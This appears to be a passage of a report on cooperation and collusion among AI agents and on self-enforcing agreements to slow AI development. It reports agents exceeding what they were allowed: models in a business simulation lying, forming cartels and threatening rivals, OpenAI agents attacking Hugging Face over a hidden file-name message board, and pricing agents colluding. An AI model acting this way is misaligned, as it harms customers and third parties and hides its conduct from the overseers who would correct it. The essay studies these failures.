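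Several failures fit neither explanation. A random number generator caused the accidents, and the absence of concessions was largely due to the scoring. Copies of one model also tend to do the same thing at the same time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating for hours because they had orders to finish a translation, although probably no user would have wanted them to go that far for it. Stopping to ask the user would have prevented this failure of control without any bargaining.

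## Building AI systems that cooperate without colluding

If skill at tasks and skill at cooperating are separate traits, as Anthropic concluded from the fight over the Python program, developers will have to train and test for cooperation directly. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a research field for this called cooperative AI, which they define as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare.

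They divide the subject into four capacities, which a self-driving car crossing several lanes of heavy traffic can illustrate. The car has to understand what the drivers around it want and whether they have noticed it. It has to communicate, for instance by signalling that it wants to pass through a lane rather than stay there. A driver may want a commitment that the car will keep moving before making room for it. Institutions, such as traffic rules and congestion charges, can improve the result for everyone without drivers having to negotiate with each other.

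Alignment research usually aims to make one machine serve one principal, which Dafoe and colleagues call vertical coordination. Cooperative AI is mainly about horizontal coordination among several principals. It takes their preferences as given and looks for ways to reach the deals those preferences allow. Dafoe and colleagues thought AI researchers had neglected this because they concentrated on games like chess and Go, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In machine learning papers, 10 to 15 per cent of citations to multi-agent research were to work on such games, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers.

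### Why ordinary training teaches agents to defect

In standard reinforcement learning, each agent treats the others as a fixed part of its surroundings. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues tested such agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players lose 1 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. A player therefore loses 1 less in any round by defecting, whatever the other does, and the agents ended up losing an average of 1.98 a round.

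In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), most language models cooperated more than people did. People cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5 per cent when their partners kept changing. Changing partners made little difference to several of the models. Google's Gemma, for example, went from 93 to 88 per cent. If an agent cooperates this readily, its principal can expect others to take advantage of it.

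Further training can remove this generosity. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models to maximise their own rewards in three games, and all became greedy. In one game, two players divide ten coins each round. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They exchange messages and then each claim some coins. If the player with the winning hand always takes everything, each player averages 50 a round. If both always claim everything, they split the coins and average 27.5. Training led to this second outcome. A small model trained against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it, sometimes by telling it that scissors beat rock, which the larger model, running with little reasoning, accepted.

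### Learning that anticipates learning

Foerster and colleagues' remedy, known as LOLA, makes an agent take account of how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. If each agent's behaviour depends on one adjustable number, θ, and *V* is an agent's expected reward, the rule for agent 1 is

*change in θ*<sub>1</sub> = δ × [∂*V*<sub>1</sub>/∂θ<sub>1</sub> + η × ∂*V*<sub>1</sub>/∂θ<sub>2</sub> × ∂²*V*<sub>2</sub>/∂θ<sub>1</sub>∂θ<sub>2</sub>]

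Here δ and η are the sizes of the two agents' learning steps. The first term in the brackets represents ordinary learning. The second term multiplies how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's behaviour by how much agent 1 can influence the direction of that change.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the probability that agent 1 cooperates is higher by *r* after agent 2 has cooperated than after it has defected. By cooperating, agent 2 loses 1 point now and gains 2*r* points in the next round. With the discount factor of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues used, agent 2 will learn to cooperate once 2 × 0.96 × *r* is greater than 1, or *r* is above 0.52. LOLA learns to reciprocate because its update includes this effect, which an ordinary learner's update leaves out. In a game played only once, the extra term is zero, because agent 2 loses 1 point by cooperating whatever agent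 1 does.

Pairs of LOLA agents lost an average of only 1.06 a round, and 81 per cent of them learned to play tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent faced an ordinary learner, it lost 1.28 and its opponent lost 1.54, so each side gains by adopting LOLA whether or not the other has. In a second game, agents collected coins of two colours, and taking a coin of the other agent's colour hurt that agent. Ordinary learners took coins indiscriminately, but about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. That share fell to about 60 per cent when the agents had to infer each other's internal settings from behaviour, as rivals usually would.

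LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. COLA and other successors corrected this or made learning more stable, but LOLA's second derivatives require too much compute for a language model with billions of parameters.

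Piche and colleagues therefore used a later method, Advantage Alignment, which needs no second derivatives. An advantage is how much better a move turned out than the agent's average result from that position. Ordinary training reinforces a move in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment uses

*own advantage + β × (sum of own past advantages) × the other agent's advantage*

where β sets the strength of the effect and recent rounds count for more in the sum. Suppose a generous move costs the agent 1 and gives the other 2, with β at 1. If the sum of past advantages is +1, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, and training encourages the move. If the sum is −1, the total is −1 − 2 = −3, and training discourages it. The agent thus learns to be generous while the relationship is going well and to retaliate when it is not.

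The table gives average scores per round in the coin-splitting game.

| What training rewarded | Score with its own kind | Score against a selfish agent | Selfish agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| The sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum of rewards resemble the less loyal billing agents in the hospital example. They do best when paired with each other and badly against a loyal opponent. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment give up some of the joint gain to protect themselves against such opponents, and a new agent trained to beat one of them learned to cooperate with it instead. The method is still unreliable. Two of eight training runs produced greedy agents, and when Piche and colleagues tried a model from another family, all three runs ended in garbled output. Training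 also requires access to the other agent's rewards, which a company has when it trains against copies of its own agent but not when it trains against a competitor's.

### Paying others to cooperate

LOLA agents influence others only through their moves in the game. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, let agents give each other rewards directly. First, the agents play, and each receives its reward from the game plus any gifts. Each then adjusts its behaviour to earn more of both, and they play again. Finally, each giver adjusts its gifts to maximise

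*its own reward from the second game − the cost of its gifts*

The second game is necessary because a gift has no effect until the recipient has learned from it.

In the simplest test, one agent must pull a lever and lose 1 point so that the other can go through a door and gain 10. Ordinary learning agents never managed this, because neither would pull the lever without a reward. Agents that could learn what rewards to give each other came close to the best possible total of 9. In a harder game, apples grew only while a river was clean. One agent specialised in cleaning, and the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

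When only one side could give rewards, the results were less equal. In a prisoner's dilemma against an ordinary learner, the giver rewarded its partner for cooperating while defecting itself. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from misusing this power, and their agents had no way to refuse a reward. Agents can also free-ride, since everyone benefits when somebody else uses its own resources to encourage good behaviour. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) notes that the first agents to learn to reward or punish others tend to be exploited. Rewards of a fixed size can also stop working when the stakes change, so *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) has agents adapt them.

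In 2025, Hammond and colleagues still listed applying such methods to the most advanced models as future work. The closest equivalent for language models so far is the payment contracts that agents negotiate with each other.

### Training with varied partners

Agents may learn to cooperate without any special learning rule. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models, which predict what comes next as language models do, on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random, and had to work out which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves. These agents learned to cooperate, whereas agents that trained only against other learners, or that knew who their partner was, learned to defect.

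This cooperation arises from mutual extortion. An agent that faces many kinds of partner learns to adapt to each one during a game, so a partner can extort it by rewarding it for accepting an unfair pattern of play. Weis and colleagues froze one such agent's weights and trained another agent against it, and the second learned to extort the first. When they trained two extortioners against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. They expect the method to scale because language models also adapt within a conversation and learn from varied data, but their evidence comes from small networks in one game.

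Training with varied partners also helps when agents' interests don't conflict. Researchers often test this in Overcooked, a game where two cooks share a kitchen. An agent that has trained only with copies of itself may depend on habits that a new partner doesn't share. *PopGen* (2026) generates training partners from written descriptions. When a new partner only served soup, an agent trained this way put about five onions in the pot per game, while an agent trained with copies of itself put in none. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to free-riding, because an agent whose training partner does the work may never learn to do it.

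The main difficulty, however, may be unfamiliar situations rather than unfamiliar partners. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that agents failed with strangers largely because the strangers led them into situations the agents had never seen, and concluded that the original Overcooked game is a poor test of coordination. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that training in many different kitchens works better than training with many different partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports that combining the two works better than earlier methods when tested with simulated human partners.

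### Shared fisheries and contests

In GovSim, the best models sustained a shared resource in only 54 per cent of cases. The test usually has five agents running on the same model. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules. A lake holds up to 100 units of fish. Each round, the agents privately decide how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 units. The stock collapses if it falls below 5, and a game lasts at most 12 rounds.

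Five agents can take 10 units each per round forever, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If each takes 11, the stock falls to 90, then 70, then 30, and runs out in the fourth round. The agents catch 195 units altogether, instead of the 600 they would catch in twelve rounds at 10 each. Even if only one agent takes 11 and the others keep to 10, the fish run out in the sixth round.

The original study, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), found that agents overused the resource by 22 per cent when they couldn't talk. Asking them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resource last four rounds longer, with each round representing a month. This suggests that many of the failures came from poor foresight rather than greed, so more capable models might be expected to avoid them. But *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length became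 free-riders when a group had to contribute to something that benefited everyone. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites evidence that capable models can fail to coordinate even when coordinating requires no sacrifice.

Newer models still struggle in harder versions. In one set-up in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents lasted 10.8 rounds on average, but only 1.4 agents per group survived. In two others, groups of GPT-5.4 Mini agents lasted seven rounds and no agents survived. Anthropic saw a similar failure with a more realistic resource, a system with limited capacity for running jobs. The agents sharing it had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

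GovSim gives every agent the same rights, but companies and states rarely have equal rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) adds an agent that can take everything left in the pool. The Concordia contest tested competitors' language model agents with unfamiliar partners in a wider range of written scenarios, from haggling to collective action. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, found that the agents were far from cooperating reliably, especially when they needed to persuade others or enforce norms.

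### When cooperation becomes collusion

In all these tests, cooperation counts as success because everyone whose welfare matters is a player. The same behaviour is collusion when sellers use it to keep prices high, because their customers, who are not players, pay more.

Suppose four sellers each pay 10 for an item, and 100 customers will buy it from the cheapest seller at any price up to 20. If all four charge 20 and split the customers equally, each makes a profit of 250 a round. A seller that charges 19.99 makes almost 1,000 once, but then makes nothing if the others respond by permanently cutting their prices to 10. A seller therefore does better to keep its price at 20 if it values profit one round later at more than 75 per cent of the same profit now. With eight sellers, the figure is 87.5 per cent. Sellers whose software changes prices every few minutes easily meet this condition,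 because so short a delay hardly reduces the value of a profit. To keep the price at 20, the sellers need the same reciprocity that agents learn when trained with LOLA.

In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs can learn to collude on their own. Their programs set prices in a simulated market without communicating, and earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other retaliated, and the two gradually raised their prices again. Fish and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models setting prices also reached collusive outcomes without instructions to do so.

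Anthropic's 2026 experiment put three to eight agents in a similar market, where each paid the same wholesale price and was told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but identical prices alone don't prove it, because fierce competition would also drive every price to the same level, just above cost. The agents also ran on similar models, which tend to choose the same strategy, so more varied agents might find it harder to collude.

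Competition law deals much better with agents that negotiate a minimum price than with agents that only watch a listings board. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices". Both generally allow a company to watch its rivals' public prices and respond independently, even if prices rise as a result. Agents that negotiate leave written evidence, although a court would still have to decide whether their owners had agreed to anything. Agents that only watch listings make no agreement that a court could find. Banning the higher prices that result would be difficult, because a seller can hardly ignore what its competitors charge.

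Prosecutors have more grounds for a case when competitors share a pricing service. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to other landlords. That approach doesn't cover companies that merely buy the same general-purpose model. Because a pricing agent is software, investigators could copy it, simulate a price cut by a rival and see whether the agent retaliates. Calvano and colleagues used this kind of test, but a language model might recognise it and behave differently.

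### Does cooperative skill do more good than harm?

The same skills can also serve deception and coercion. An agent that understands what others want also knows where they are vulnerable, and one that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. In training, Weis and colleagues' agents learned extortion on the way to cooperation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that a language model could steer another model's learning, either to exploit it or to benefit both models.

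Dafoe and colleagues reply that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. By definition, cooperation benefits those who take part, while improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, as two chess players who both train hard may remain evenly matched. They add that larger cooperative groups have tended to prevail over smaller predatory ones in evolution and in human history.

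The chess comparison works best for skills that only move wealth from one party to another, as Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge. It fails in Chicken, where letting both drivers bind themselves made crashes more likely and left both worse off. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that mutual increases in destructive power often cancel out through deterrence, as with nuclear weapons, but this depends on nobody making a serious mistake. The comparison also holds only if improvements are widely shared, but in Project Deal, people with better negotiating agents gained at the expense of those with weaker ones.

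Dafoe and colleagues also suggest concentrating on skills that favour cooperation. Contracts that bind several parties may be safer than one-sided commitments, which are well suited to making threats. Trusted mediators and hardware that can verify observations help honest parties more than liars. Ordinary conversation may be fairly safe too, because an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. These distinctions protect the parties to an interaction better than they protect outsiders. The sellers used their private channel for ordinary conversation, and the customers could not protect themselves by ignoring it. A contract among several parties can also set up a cartel, and software could enforce such a contract even if no court would.

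### What competitive and cooperative training do to agents

Developers now train agents to work with and against each other, and either kind of training can go wrong. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude models competing in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest, lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training that made the models resistant to hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training of Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that training was the cause, though it doesn't show which of the two was responsible. Leaving out the training against hostile agents also creates a problem, because a company wants its agent to resist manipulation.

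Purely cooperative training can make agents too ready to follow each other. In 2026 a group of OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. They built a hidden message board out of file names and used it to share methods of attack, and one justified continuing by saying that its peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subordinates of other agents played an important part. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have reinforced bad behaviour more than caused it.

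Rewarding each agent for its share of a group's success could lead agents to claim credit for others' work or hide their own so that nobody could copy it. Using another model to penalise misconduct may teach agents to conceal it.

Agents like those trained with Advantage Alignment avoid both blind deference and constant aggression, but conditional cooperation also keeps a cartel together. Developers could include outsiders' welfare in the reward. In the example with four sellers, however, raising the price from 10 to 20 moves 1,000 from customers to sellers and leaves the total unchanged, so a reward for total welfare would not discourage the increase. The reward would have to give more weight to customers than to sellers, but no seller has a reason to choose such an agent unless its competitors must use one too.

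## Agreements between states and companies with no authority above them

No authority can impose rules on every government in the way that a government can require every seller in a market to use a well-behaved pricing agent. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps to it because breaking it would leave it worse off. Companies that pledge to slow down together are in much the same position when no law backs their pledges.

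### How long cheating can stay hidden

In the hospital game, mutual restraint earned each side 3 and mutual aggression 1, while a lone aggressor got 5 and its victim 0. Suppose two states play this game every month. Each shows restraint until the other is aggressive, and is then aggressive forever. If δ is the discount factor, the value now of receiving 1 next month, permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later month. Restraint is at least as good if

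3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5

The threat is credible because aggression is the best reply to a rival that will be aggressive anyway.

If cheating goes undetected for two months, the cheater collects 5 twice before the punishment starts. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.71. For *n* undetected months, the condition is δⁿ ≥ 0.5.

The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the game will end. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each month that one side wins the AI race outright and no longer needs the other's cooperation. Even perfectly patient states then have a monthly discount factor of 0.95, and for an agreement to hold, they must be able to detect cheating within 13 months. If the chance is 10 per cent, they must be able to detect it within six. Verification, or checking whether parties are keeping an agreement, therefore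 makes deals possible between parties that expect the contest to end soon. It can't help if both know exactly when the contest will end. Both would cheat in the last month, so neither would have a reason to comply in the month before, and so on back to the start.

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation. If they catch a cheater with probability *x* each month, restraint is worthwhile when *x* is at least (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.8, a 25 per cent chance is enough.

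False alarms are more of a problem. If inspectors wrongly report a violation in 2 per cent of months, an agreement with permanent punishment has only a 62 per cent chance of lasting two years. The states could instead punish for two months and then return to restraint, which deters cheating if δ is at least 0.62 and inspectors detect it immediately.

### Why wide treaties tend to be shallow

When an agreement has many parties, responding to a defection by returning to aggression also punishes those that behaved well. They may prefer to continue without the defector, in which case the threat is not credible. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied how many states would stay in a pollution treaty if the remaining members always did what was best for themselves after one left.

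His reasoning also applies to precautions against AI accidents. Suppose each of ten identical states chooses how many units of precaution to take. Each unit is worth 1 to every state, and taking *q* units costs a state *q*²/2. A state acting alone takes 1 unit. Members of a treaty also count the benefits to each other, so each member takes 3 units if the treaty has three members and 10 units if it has ten.

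| Treaty | Units per member | Member's payoff | Its payoff if it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9.5 | – |
| Three members | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Four members | 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| Ten members | 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

All ten states would be far better off in the full treaty than without one, but each would gain by leaving it, because the other nine would cut their precautions only from 10 units to 9 while the state that left would save nearly all the cost of its own precautions. In this example, no treaty with more than three members is stable, and a three-member treaty achieves only 12 per cent of the possible gain. Barrett found that self-enforcing treaties can attract many members when full cooperation would bring little benefit, but usually only a few when it would bring a lot.

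Asking less of members can help, as Finus and Maus argued in *Modesty May Pay!* (2008). Suppose the treaty required each member to provide only 0.3 units per member state. With ten members, each would provide 3 units and receive a payoff of 25.5. A state that left would receive 24.8, so all ten would stay and achieve 40 per cent of the possible gain. But this depends on the remaining members keeping to the modest formula after a state leaves, when they would do better to raise the requirement.

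Trade measures can keep states in a deeper treaty. In the example, losing access to the members' markets would have to lower a state's payoff by at least 31.5 to keep all ten in the full treaty. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside it, and from 1990 it also had a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. Such payments work only if the payers are bound to stay. In the example, three members would together gain 7.5 if a fourth joined, and the fourth would need only 1.5 to join. But once it had joined, each of the original three would get 13.5 after paying its share, and could get 15.5 by leaving.

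Barrett's result is less discouraging for AI if only two or three states can build the most advanced systems. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks a slowdown could begin with the United States and China alone, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Agreement would be harder if training these systems became cheap enough for ten states.

Restricting access to advanced chips is an obvious trade measure because few companies can make them. A treaty could guarantee chips to members and deny them to everyone else. Export controls that stay in place whatever China does may protect an American lead, but they give China no reason to join a treaty.

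### Inspections that expose the inspected

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is finding inspections that prove compliance without revealing enough to endanger the inspected state. They found this problem in the arms races between the great powers before the Second World War and between the superpowers in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq had reason to worry that inspectors would help its enemies choose targets, and American and British aircraft bombed it in 1998.

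The two requirements can conflict in the repeated game. With a discount factor of 0.8, inspectors must catch at least 25 per cent of violations each month. Suppose continued restraint is worth 3 a month and, without inspections, a surprise attack would be worth the equivalent of 2 a month to the attacker. Inspections raise the value of an attack by revealing targets. If every 10 percentage points of detection add 0.2 to that value, inspections are safe until they catch 50 per cent of violations, so any rate between 25 and 50 per cent works. If every 10 points add 0.5, inspections are safe only up to 20 per cent, so no detection rate is both safe and sufficient.

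An inspector inside an AI data centre might learn how to steal a model or where to sabotage the building. Under MAIM, the arrangement in which states threaten each other's AI projects, a complete register of data centres would also be a list of targets. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests keeping military computers separate, which would remove some of the danger, but the register would still list targets. Methods that show what kind of work a chip is doing, without revealing the model or the data, could do more to ease the trade-off between inspection and security.

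### What inspectors could check

A treaty that limited AI training would need inspectors to look for undeclared data centres, count the chips in declared ones, and find out what those chips were doing.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the consumption of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, and cites an estimate that only around 500 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. A state could still power a secret site with something like a naval reactor, some of which produce more than 100 megawatts. A cluster of 5,000 such chips would be easier to hide because it would need only about 6.5 megawatts, much less than many factories. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore proposes several overlapping checks, including infrared satellite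 images, suppliers' records and visits to suspicious sites. States already use spies and satellites for similar purposes, but these methods have had little testing against a government that is trying to hide AI chips.

Physical inspection of declared sites needs no new technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now. The approach follows the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines visits with cameras, environmental samples and accounts of nuclear material. But visits take a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. This limitation matters more for AI than for uranium, because an operator can switch chips from answering customers' questions to training a new model without moving anything. The most demanding form of AI audit, which would add hardware tests and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

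Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether a chip's power consumption can be used to tell AI training from ordinary use. They attached a probe to a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They then tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use, testing a detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. The detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the four disguises.

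This is a good result for one chip, but a treaty would have to cover hundreds of thousands. If a detector mistook 3 per cent of honest readings for training, a site with 10,000 chips would produce 300 false alarms at every check. Repeated readings would help if the errors were random, but not if the same honest program caused a false alarm every time.

Metering a whole site is simpler and less intrusive, but easier to fool. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested five loads that were not training, and the detectors scored all five as training. One was a decoy that copied training's alternation between computing and communicating. The closer probe can also be fooled, because it relies on the step in which training updates the model, and a decoy can perform that step and discard the result. A state could run harmless decoys at many sites until inspectors stopped responding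 to alarms. Power readings are therefore more useful for justifying a visit than for proving a violation.

Other methods are at an earlier stage. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) trained a classifier on more than 1,400 records from software that already monitors chips. This method needs no new equipment, but a state would have to trust readings from its rival's machines. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines training hidden inside work declared as ordinary use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all data entering and leaving a cluster so that both sides could check it later. The design is schematic, and the device couldn't reveal chips that a state never declared.

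### Which old treaties are good models

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which took years to build in yards that were hard to hide. Rivals could count the ships without inspectors, and a state that broke the treaty could not gain much before the others responded. But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in those instead. It lapsed in 1936 after Japan withdrew.

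The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme in breach of it. Violations are hard to detect because the fermenters that grow a weapon can also make vaccines, and they fit in an ordinary building. Nuclear inspections failed in Iraq, where inspectors visited declared sites for years while the government secretly pursued a bomb.

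The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a more encouraging case. It banned a whole class of weapon, so inspectors needed to find only one such missile to show a violation. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. However, the treaty was signed six years after negotiations began, and it ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile.

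Data centres, like battleships, are large, expensive and slow to build, while ideas for better training methods are more like biological research. An agreement limiting chips and data centres is therefore more likely to hold than one limiting research. But a fixed limit on chips would restrict AI less as training methods improved. If efficiency doubled every year, the same chips could do four times as much after two years. A state with data centres for ordinary use could start forbidden training the same day, whereas a navy without battleships would have to build them first. A limit on the number of data centres is also harder to police than a total ban, but a ban would give up most of AI's benefits.

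### Proposals to slow the leading companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement. By one count that evening, signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

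Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement understated the danger. He objected in particular to its promise of better "security measures" and "oversight", which he thought would be useless against a system that could improve itself. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and allowed people with different views of the risk to sign. The vagueness also meant that the companies that signed gave up nothing until someone built the tools and decided to use them.

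In September, the heads of the largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. In repeated-game terms, outside evaluators could make cheating visible sooner, but the accord sets no punishment for a company they catch.

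Amodei set out a plan for legislation on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the terms:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
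- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.
- Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advanced across the industry.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the wait might be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, and it postponed training its next model from November to January. One would expect the gap between 14 days and 60 or 90 in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company will accept more restraint if its rivals must do the same. Amodei makes this argument, writing that "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public.

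David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. His main argument is that testing and audits are fixed costs. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2 per cent of revenue at a company that earned $10 billion and 40 per cent at one that earned $50 million. Sacks was especially concerned about the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. Amodei's terms are for frontier models, so a high threshold could exempt most of these small models. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards, so a high threshold would leave some of the danger unaddressed.

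The accusation applies more to the testing rules than to the waiting period. A company that already has the best model has the most to gain from using it to build the next one, so a mandatory wait could set the leader back more than its rivals. But a general limit on the speed of progress might also protect the leader from being overtaken.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected Trump to veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now support safety legislation.

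### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Companies could agree to slow AI development without waiting for Congress, but competition law makes this risky. Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed the July statement but warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues. If rival laboratories agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for better products, much as they would under an ordinary agreement to restrict output.

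Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. European law allows some agreements whose benefits reach consumers, but in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement to slow AI development would differ from the diesel case because its purpose would be to protect people outside it, but the companies would have to convince a court that it did so and that nothing less restrictive would work.

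Some forms of cooperation are much safer. A company can decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did, and companies can jointly ask the government for a law that binds them all. Sharing information about dangerous behaviour or developing common tests is easier to defend than agreeing on release dates, particularly if the companies don't discuss prices or product plans.

Official encouragement doesn't make an agreement legal. In September, the legislators behind three state AI laws called on the laboratories to work together (New York State Assembly, 2026), but their call doesn't suspend federal competition law. In 1940 the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies that had fixed prices with the knowledge of federal officials. The Defense Production Act does give companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has formally sponsored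 for national defence. The White House accord might have been less risky for its signatories anyway, since it concerns audits and oversight rather than a joint delay.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

A law that bound every American company would still not cover China. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held talks on AI in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting limits on the technology. During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they agreed to continue the talks in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a statement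 by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that the dialogue had begun.

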